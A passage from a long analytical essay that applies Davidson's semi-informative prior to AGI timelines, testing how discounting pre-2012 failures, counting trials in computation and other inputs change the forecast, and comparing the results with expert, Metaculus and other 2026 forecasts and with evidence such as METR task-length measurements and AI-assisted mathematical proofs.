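His historical examples favour the other reading. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and they had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, and by 1969 people had landed on the Moon. Both periods start shortly before the field's big breakthrough and leave out the earlier, unproductive years. A success rate taken from such periods describes research that already has a working method, which is closer to AI since 2012 than to AI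 in 1970.

The upper limit of 1/100 comes from technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, so it already applies to the new era. Davidson calculated the limit of 1/130, based on transformative technologies, for 1957, but thought it would be similar in later years because general technological progress has been fairly steady. The mathematical conjectures are relevant mainly if AGI depends on a single insight. In that case computers matter less and old and new years are more alike, so the weight on old evidence is close to 1 and the two readings agree.

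The highest figures in the table depend on a yearly probability above the limit. On the old-year reading, a weight of 0.1 gives a new year a probability of 1/30, more than three times the limit of 1/100. If an old year is kept at 1/300, staying within the limit requires a weight of at least one third, which caps the forecast for 2050 at about 15%. Davidson attached little importance to the exact limits, so exceeding them casts doubt on the 33% figure but doesn't rule it out.

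A forecaster can also hold fixed the 25% chance of AGI within a century of 1956, as in the earlier calculation, and so avoid choosing between the two readings. At half weight this gives 8.5% for 2050, between the readings' 6.6% and 11.1%. That seems the most defensible choice for someone whose 1/300 came from the record of ambitious technologies, since Davidson's judgement was the 25% and the 1/300 only restates it.

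### Half a virtual success

Davidson considered values of v from 0.5 to 1 reasonable. With v at 0.5, the chance of no AGI in the next m years is very nearly the square root of A/(A + 2m), where A is N + 28.5 + 112 × a0. Each old failure at full weight adds 2 to A, compared with 1 to the equivalent term when there is one virtual success (v = 1). The forecasts are therefore lower with v at 0.5, and discounting old failures removes more from A. These figures again treat 1/N as the probability of AGI in a new-era year.

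| First-trial probability | 2030, weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | 2050, weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 11.0% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 37.7% | 19.8% | 13.5% |
| 1/50 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| 1/100 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 14.7% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| 1/300 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.39% | 0.37% | 0.35% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

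At 1/300, dropping the old record now multiplies the 2050 forecast by 1.31, compared with 1.17 before, but the increase is still only 1.6 percentage points.

Part of the fall in the forecasts is an artifact of holding N fixed. With half a virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies slightly less than a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research. Raising the first-trial probability to about 1/259 restores the 25%, and the forecast for 2050 then runs from 5.5% at full weight to 7.4% at zero weight. This range is close to the original 6.1% to 7.1%, so the choice between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes matters little for someone who started from the 25% figure.

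### Counting trials in computation

The picture changes more when trials are increases in computation. The formula keeps its shape:

m/(G + a0 × n0 + n1 + m)

Every quantity is now measured in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, of the computation used in the largest training run. G is the growth at which the forecaster originally expected even odds of success, and it replaces the N − 1 used when the unit was years. The old era's growth is n0, the new era's growth so far is n1, and the growth still to come is m. The earlier rough split, which starts from the computation one dollar could buy in 1956, gives 12 for n0 and 9 for n1.

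For G, Davidson reasoned that a 1% increase in researchers was worth about a 5% increase in computation. A research field typically grows about 4% a year, so one year of growth was worth 20% more computation. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, even odds of AGI come after 299 such increases, which together raise computation by about 24 orders of magnitude.

Davidson's biological comparisons give other values. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years, which is 18 orders of magnitude above the 1956 starting point. The nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution performed about 10^41, which is 35 orders of magnitude above it. Davidson thought the lifetime figure was probably too low for AGI and the evolutionary figure probably too high. The largest known training run has already used about 500 times the lifetime figure without producing AGI, an outcome to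 which anyone who gave even odds of AGI by that point had assigned a 50% probability.

The forecaster also has to assume a value for m. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a regression to twelve leading models from 2012 to 2026 and estimates growth of about 3.5-fold a year, which would add 2.2 orders of magnitude by the end of 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, growth at current rates is technically feasible until around 2030, and experts disagree about what happens afterwards. A slowdown could come sooner. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's spending projections and found that the company's computation would grow at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

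For the years after 2030, this calculation assumes that spending on the largest run stays constant and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as Davidson assumed for the years after 2036. This adds 2.4 orders of magnitude over two decades to the 2.2 assumed to the end of 2030, for a total of 4.6 to the end of 2050.

| Growth at even odds (G) | 2030, weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | 2050, weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
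|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (brain lifetime) | 7.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 14.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| 24 (from 1/300) | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| 35 (evolution) | 4.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With G at 24, the chance of AGI by 2030 at full weight is more than four times the calendar-year figure of 1.1%. The next four years contain 28 trials in Davidson's units of 20% growth, instead of 4. The forecast for 2050 rises much less, from 6.1% to 9.3%, because growth is assumed to slow after 2030. If computation kept growing 3.5-fold a year until 2050, the chance would be 22.5%, but the largest run would be 13.1 orders of magnitude, or about ten trillion times, larger than today's. That is very hard to believe, given that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* already compares the energy used in leading training runs with the budgets of medium-sized cities and small countries.

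The count in this version already discounts the old years. A forecaster who chose a weight of 0.3 because computation grew slowly before 2012 should therefore use a weight of 1 here, to avoid counting the slow growth twice. A lower weight makes sense only for a separate reason, such as the belief that no program running on a 1960s computer could have been an AGI, however fast computers were improving.

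The ambiguity about 1/300 also affects these probabilities. Counting 24 orders of magnitude from 1956 puts even odds at roughly 10^30 operations. Giving the old evidence a weight of 0 while leaving G at 24 moves the start of the count to 2012 and the even-odds point to around 10^42, which is higher than the evolutionary estimate. A forecaster who wants to ignore the old failures but still thinks 10^30 is about right has to cut G to 12. The chance of AGI is then 9.5% by 2030 and 18% by 2050, compared with 6.3% and 12.2% in the table.

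In his own treatment of the evolutionary estimate, Davidson avoids this problem by setting both ends of the range. He ruled out AGI below 10^21 operations and put even odds at 10^41, so G is 20 and only the 5.7 orders of magnitude above 10^21 count as failures. This gives 7.9% by 2030 and 15.2% by 2050 without a discount weight.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from a starting forecast that uses calendar years, one virtual success, a weight of 0.3 and a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a new-era year. The starting forecast gives a probability of AGI of 1.2% by 2030 and 6.8% by 2050.

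| Input | Change | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 0.4% to 3.0% | 2.3% to 15.5% |
| Era it describes | New to old | 1.2% to 3.2% | 6.8% to 16.6% |
| Definition of a trial | Calendar year to computation (G = 24, full weight) | 1.2% to 4.7% | 6.8% to 9.3% |
| Discount weight | 1 to 0 | 1.1% to 1.3% | 6.1% to 7.1% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 1.1% to 1.2% | 6.0% to 6.8% |
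| Start of the new era | 2012 to 2020 | No visible change | 6.8% to 6.9% |

The first-trial probability matters most at both dates, followed by the definition of a trial for 2030 and the era that the first-trial probability describes for 2050. If trials are counted in computation, the growth rate after 2030 also ranks near the top, since it can move the 2050 forecast from 9.3% to 22.5%. The discount weight matters much less than any of these, even though the table covers its whole possible range and covers only the range that Davidson favoured for the first-trial probability.

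This agrees with Davidson's ranking for 2036, in which the first-trial probability ranked first, then the definition of a trial, forecasts of research inputs and the start date. The weight ranks higher only on the old-year reading, where lowering it also raises the first-trial probability for new years.

Assumptions that raise the probability of AGI reinforce each other. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 for an old year and a weight of 0.3 on the old evidence, the chance of AGI is 6.2% by 2030 and 28% by 2050.

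### Current forecasts

Most people who forecast AGI today give much higher numbers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel made between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

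The median expert gave an 80% chance of it happening at all. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though these are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. Superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier forecasting questions, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

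Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI sooner. Their median answer to Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was June 2033 in late 2025 and moved to November 2030 by mid-2026. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the criteria, a single system has to pass a Turing test, show robotic skills and score well on tests of knowledge and programming. The wiki adds that a system could meet all of these criteria and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers.

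The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a narrower milestone will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again by August.

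| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard example (1/300 for a new year, weight 0.3) | Software does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost | 1.2% by 2030, 6.8% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in all non-physical work | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | About 40% by 2047 |
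| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a fixed set of tests | 50% by November 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI matters more to an AI company's coding than all its engineers | 50% by mid-2028 |

### What accounts for the gap

Definitions explain some of the difference between these forecasts, and probably much of why the Metaculus forecast is so early. They explain little of the gap between the standard example and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's definition is easier to meet than Davidson's on cost, but it requires a very high level of skill and agreement among most of the panel that a system has reached that level. Such differences seem unlikely to turn 7% into 40%.

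Discounting the old failures can't close the gap either. To reach 40% with a weight of 0.3, a forecaster would need a first-trial probability of about 1/5 for a new-era year, which means expecting AGI within about five years of 2012. The Metaculus forecast is even harder to match, because the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is only 21% even if the old record gets zero weight and the first-trial probability is almost 1.

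The panel's figures imply a chance of AGI of about 1.7% a year until 2039 and about 2.6% a year from then until 2050. In the standard example, by contrast, the yearly chance can only fall, because each further year without AGI is evidence that the chance is low. The panellists seem to think research progress accumulates, so that a year without AGI can still bring it closer.

That view rests on how good AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which the standard example leaves out. When Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward, they cited new measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Kokotajlo's group now thought this length was doubling about every four months, down from its previous estimate of five and a half.

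Forecasters who do use such evidence have lately tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. METR reported just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its system's solution to one in September 2026.

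Those misses are a reason to think the panel's 40% might be too low, but they are weaker evidence about AGI than about the tests, as chess showed. Todd also noted that employment and economic growth have not yet changed much, which is what most forecasters had expected.

By Bayes' rule, to raise the probability from 6.8% (odds of about 1 to 14) to 40% (odds of 2 to 3), the omitted evidence would have to be about nine times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. If 1/300 applies to an old-era year, the forecast starts at 16.6% and the evidence has to be only about three times as likely. Systems that do a day's programming work and solve famous problems in mathematics could plausibly provide a factor of nine.

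Matching the Metaculus date requires much stronger evidence. To raise the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 from 1.2% to 50%, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 80, or by about 20 if the forecaster counts trials in computation and starts from 4.7%. That evidence would have to show that very little work remains, but Forrester found weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra that count against this, such as losing what it learns when a session ends.

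A forecaster who makes this adjustment has to keep it separate from the choice of first-trial probability. Someone who raised that probability from 1/300 to 1/100 because recent systems are impressive, and then multiplied the odds by nine for the same reason, would be counting the same evidence twice and would arrive at 62% for 2050.

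## Checking and reporting a discounted forecast

A forecaster can count the same evidence twice even without changing the first-trial probability, because some of that evidence may have already influenced the discount weight. This is the first thing to check in a finished forecast.

### Evidence that counts twice

Suppose a forecaster gives the old failures a weight of 0.3 because deep learning made later years more promising. The forecaster then raises the odds of AGI by 2050 ninefold because deep learning systems have become so capable.

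| Treatment of the old record | AGI by 2050 | After multiplying the odds by nine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 6.1% | 37% |
| Weight 0.3, with 1/300 for a new-era year | 6.8% | 40% |
| Weight 0.3, with 1/300 for an old-era year | 16.6% | 64% |

If 1/300 describes a new-era year, the overlap adds less than three percentage points. If it describes an old-era year, the discount roughly triples the odds before the forecaster has looked at any AI systems. If the factor of nine reflected everything the forecaster had learned about deep learning, the discount has already supplied about a factor of three, so only about three is left. Applying that remaining factor to the discounted record gives 37%, the same as applying the full nine to an undiscounted record.

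A forecaster can use research inputs (growth in computation, spending and researchers) to set the weight, and results (test scores, task lengths and mathematical proofs) to make the later adjustment. The two overlap, because more computation is part of the reason the results improved. The forecaster therefore has to judge how surprising the results are given how much the inputs grew.

A forecaster can check that the weight and the adjustment rest on separate evidence by removing one item, such as GPT-6 Astra, and seeing which numbers change. If the forecaster would revise both, the forecast counts that item twice.

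Forecasters who claim to ignore all news about AI methods can't use that news to justify a discount. Davidson's isolated forecaster, for example, has never heard of deep learning or the ImageNet contest, so can't discount the years before 2012 for lacking them. The annual figures on research inputs would show that computation began growing faster around 2010, which could justify a weight of about 0.3. But the same figures could also justify counting trials in computation and leaving the weight at 1.

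Anyone who discounts old evidence because of deep learning is no longer considering that evidence in isolation, and must also account for other recent evidence, including what current systems still do badly.

### What the model would have said in 2012

The next check is to run the model from an earlier date. At the start of 2012, with all 56 earlier failures at full weight, the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 was 15/(N + 70), which is 4% with a first-trial probability of 1/300 (N = 300) and 21% under Laplace's rule (N = 2).

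AGI didn't arrive, which counts slightly in favour of the lower figure. The first forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 96% and the second gave it 79%, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Someone who began with even odds on the two would now favour the first by 55% to 45%. The ratio would reach 3 to 1 only if AGI still hadn't arrived 220 years after 2012.

Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence for a forecaster's settings, but a forecaster should change settings that fail it badly. For example, Laplace's rule with no weight on the old record gave AGI a 94% chance of arriving by 2026.

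The test must also use only what people knew at the time. The ImageNet result came in the autumn of 2012, so nobody at the start of that year could have discarded the old record because of it. Full weight is therefore the fair setting for a forecast made then, even if the same forecaster would choose a weight of 0.3 today.

### Riemann and Navier–Stokes

Because AGI offers only one outcome to check, a forecaster can also try the method on other problems that resisted decades of work. Famous mathematical problems suit this well because their wording is fixed long in advance and a computer can check a proof.

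In 2026, AI helped solve two of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

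On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and the proof had passed several independent checking programs.

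Davidson's model would have given the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes very little chance of being solved in 2026. This calculation assumes one virtual success and uses the AI Impacts rate for notable conjectures, 1 in 170 a year, as the first-trial probability. At the start of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for 166 years, so its chance for the year was 1/336, or 0.3%. Navier–Stokes had gone unsolved for about 90 years, so its chance was about 1/260, or 0.4%.

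Discounting would hardly have helped. If the years before 2012 get zero weight, both chances rise to 1/184, and even with no failures on record they can't exceed 1/170. Most of the error came from the starting rate, which describes how fast human mathematicians used to solve conjectures and which a discount weight doesn't change.

An obvious objection to these examples is that they come to mind because somebody solved them. Suppose 300 old problems each have a 1 in 300 chance of being solved this year, and a forecaster gets every probability right. On average one problem will be solved, and anyone who looks only at that one will think the 0.3% forecast was wrong. The laboratories add to this selection effect by choosing what to attempt and what to announce. Torres (2026) mentions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results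 in October alone. To judge the method from such a release, a forecaster would need to know how many attempts failed.

Using a list drawn up beforehand avoids most of this selection effect. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and six were still open at the start of 2026. If each had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a year, with no past failures counted, the chance of two or more solutions that year was about 1 in 2,000. This assumes that the problems are independent, but advances in AI lay behind both proofs. The model can't represent an advance that makes many hard problems easier at once, so it still fails after allowing for the selection effect.

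The Riemann hypothesis was also a famous test before anyone solved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people had named it in advance, more than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

People watching the technology were wrong too, though by much less. In June, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported results that seemed to challenge AI's promise on the fluid equations. By 3 September, the mathematician Terence Tao considered a mainly AI-generated solution increasingly realistic, according to his Mastodon post (Tao, 2026). OpenAI announced one on 8 September.

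The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to settle the hypothesis, failed, and improved a related result instead. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof came about three months later, so the failed attempt was a poor guide too, even though it was very recent and made by nearly the same system.

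Mowshowitz reported that the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and at 2035 just before the announcement. With 166 failures counted at full weight, Davidson's model gives an even-odds date 335 years away. Forecasters who used direct evidence were off by about nine years.

### When old and new data disagree

In medicine, statisticians check a borrowing method by simulation. They choose a true effect for an imaginary drug, generate thousands of trials and count how often the method gets the answer wrong. Ji explains that the FDA expects companies to do this for a range of scenarios and to document the code.

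Analysts can calculate the results exactly for a simple trial. Suppose an old trial found that a drug improved a symptom score by 2 points. The old trial and a new one each have 100 patients, and each gives an estimate with a standard error of 1 point. The analysts start with a flat prior and declare success if they are more than 97.5% sure that the drug helps the new patients. The next three columns show the results if the drug does nothing for the new patients, and the last column shows the results if it works as well as before.

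| Weight on the old trial | Average bias, in points | Typical error, in points | False positives | Chance of detecting a real 2-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 8% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 22% | 89% |

The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias with random variation. At half weight it is slightly lower than with no borrowing, even though the old trial was misleading, because the old data reduce random variation by more than they add bias. Borrowing lowers the error only when the disagreement is modest. If the old trial had found an improvement of 4 points, the typical error at half weight would be 1.5 points and the false positive rate 34%.

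Borrowing also makes the analysts look more certain than they should be. Giving the old trial full weight instead of none cuts their reported standard error from 1 point to 0.71, whether or not the old trial was a good guide.

That lesson applies to AGI, where adding old failures always narrows the range of plausible success rates. The false positive rate doesn't apply, because it describes what happens over many trials and AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Some statisticians doubt its value in drug trials as well. Ji cites Frank Harrell's argument that people making decisions need the probability that a treatment works, which long-run error rates don't provide.

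An AGI forecaster can still test a method by assuming a true probability of AGI and comparing the method's forecast with it. Suppose AGI had no chance before 2012 and has had a 3% chance every year since. The record so far, 71 years without AGI, would have had a probability of 63%, so it doesn't rule this assumption out. The true chance of AGI by 2050 would be 52%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a new-era year, the model gives 6.1% with full weight on the old evidence and 7.1% with zero weight.

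If the true chance is instead 0.1% a year, AGI by 2050 is 2.4% likely. The record is the same, so the model gives the same two forecasts. Changing the weight from one extreme to the other moves the forecast by one percentage point, while the forecast's error is about 45 points in the first case and 4 or 5 in the second.

A forecaster who takes both cases seriously shouldn't publish 6.1% to 7.1% as the range of uncertainty, because that range shows only how the forecast changes with the weight on old evidence.

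### Direct evidence of progress

In the drilling example, suppose a survey finds oil two kilometres down and the company's new rig has reached 1,800 metres. The geologists could no longer infer much from ten shallow dry wells. People who think direct evidence should replace a prior like Davidson's believe that AI is in roughly this position.

METR's measurements are probably their best evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the length of task, in human working time, that AI models complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about an hour in March 2025, on mostly software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

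If that pace continued, models would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028, after another 6.2 doublings. If each doubling took eight months instead, they would get there in early 2031. The calendar-year model doesn't take task length into account, so its probability of AGI by the end of 2030 would be 1.2% even if the tasks had stayed at one hour.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the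 acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

One argument for keeping the prior is that METR measured models on tasks with checkable answers, which are easier to train for because developers can reward correct answers automatically. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Davidson's definition of AGI covers virtually all cognitive work, including work that depends on judgement. The Riemann proof is impressive evidence about mathematics, but mathematics is unusually easy to check.

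The evidence from Anthropic is hard for outsiders to assess. The company redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Extrapolation has a poor record too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling. He extended the pattern to technology and then to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future depend more on people's beliefs about the history of technology than on technical knowledge. If so, stating a prior at least lets others examine those beliefs.

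A striking success can also push forecasts too far. In the week after the Riemann proof, prediction markets went from a 5% chance to a more than 50% chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

On balance, the direct evidence should count for much more than the prior, because it concerns the systems people are building, while the prior rests on loose comparisons with conjectures, aeroplanes and atomic bombs. The prior is still useful for working out how strong the direct evidence has to be. To multiply the odds by nine, a forecaster could hold that progress like today's had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AGI arrives by 2050 and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which seems defensible. The Metaculus date requires a factor of 80, so the second figure would have to be about 1%. It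 is hard to be that confident when progress on checkable tasks has so often failed to spread to other work.

Once the forecast includes this adjustment, the discount weight matters even less by comparison. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a new-era year and a factor of nine, reducing the weight from full to zero raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 37% to 41%. Halving the factor at a weight of 0.3 lowers it from 40% to 25%, so extra effort is better spent on estimating the factor than the weight.

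### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to redo the calculation with different settings. The table shows what a report could state for the standard example with a weight of 0.3.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost |
| Boundary | Start of 2012, when deep learning began to take over, leaving 56 old failures and 15 new ones |
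| Discount weight and reason | 0.3, because the largest training runs grew about 0.3 times as fast in the old era |
| First-trial probability and its era | 1/300 for a new-era year, with one virtual success |
| Range fixed in advance | Weights from 0.06 to 1, giving 1.1% to 1.2% by 2030 and 6.1% to 7.0% by 2050 |
| Weight at which the conclusion changes | None, if the conclusion is that AGI by 2050 is less than 10% likely |
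| Adjustment for direct evidence | The factor applied to the odds, the evidence behind it and the resulting forecast |

The forecaster should choose both the weight and its range before calculating any results. Otherwise, they could easily stop at whichever weight gives a comfortable answer. The range in the table covers the weights implied by different measures of research inputs, except for one measure that implied a weight above 1.

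To find the weight at which a conclusion changes, first state the conclusion as a threshold, such as a 10% chance of AGI by 2050. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability that describes a new-era year, the forecast equals a threshold q when

a0 = (m/q − N − 14 − m)/56

For the standard example, m is 24, N is 300 and q is 0.1, which gives a weight of −1.75. No weight between 0 and 1 can raise the forecast to 10%, so readers can accept the conclusion even if they would have chosen a different weight. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a threshold of 15%, the forecast equals the threshold at a weight of 0.39. Lower weights put the forecast above 15% and higher weights put it below, so a disagreement over whether to use 0.3 or 0.5 is worth pursuing because it changes the conclusion.

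If 1/300 describes an old-era year, N changes with the weight and the formula doesn't apply. Solving the forecast directly gives a weight of about 0.57 for the 10% threshold. The standard example's conclusion then fails at a weight of 0.3, where the chance of AGI by 2050 is 16.6%, although every other entry in the first four rows of the table could stay the same.
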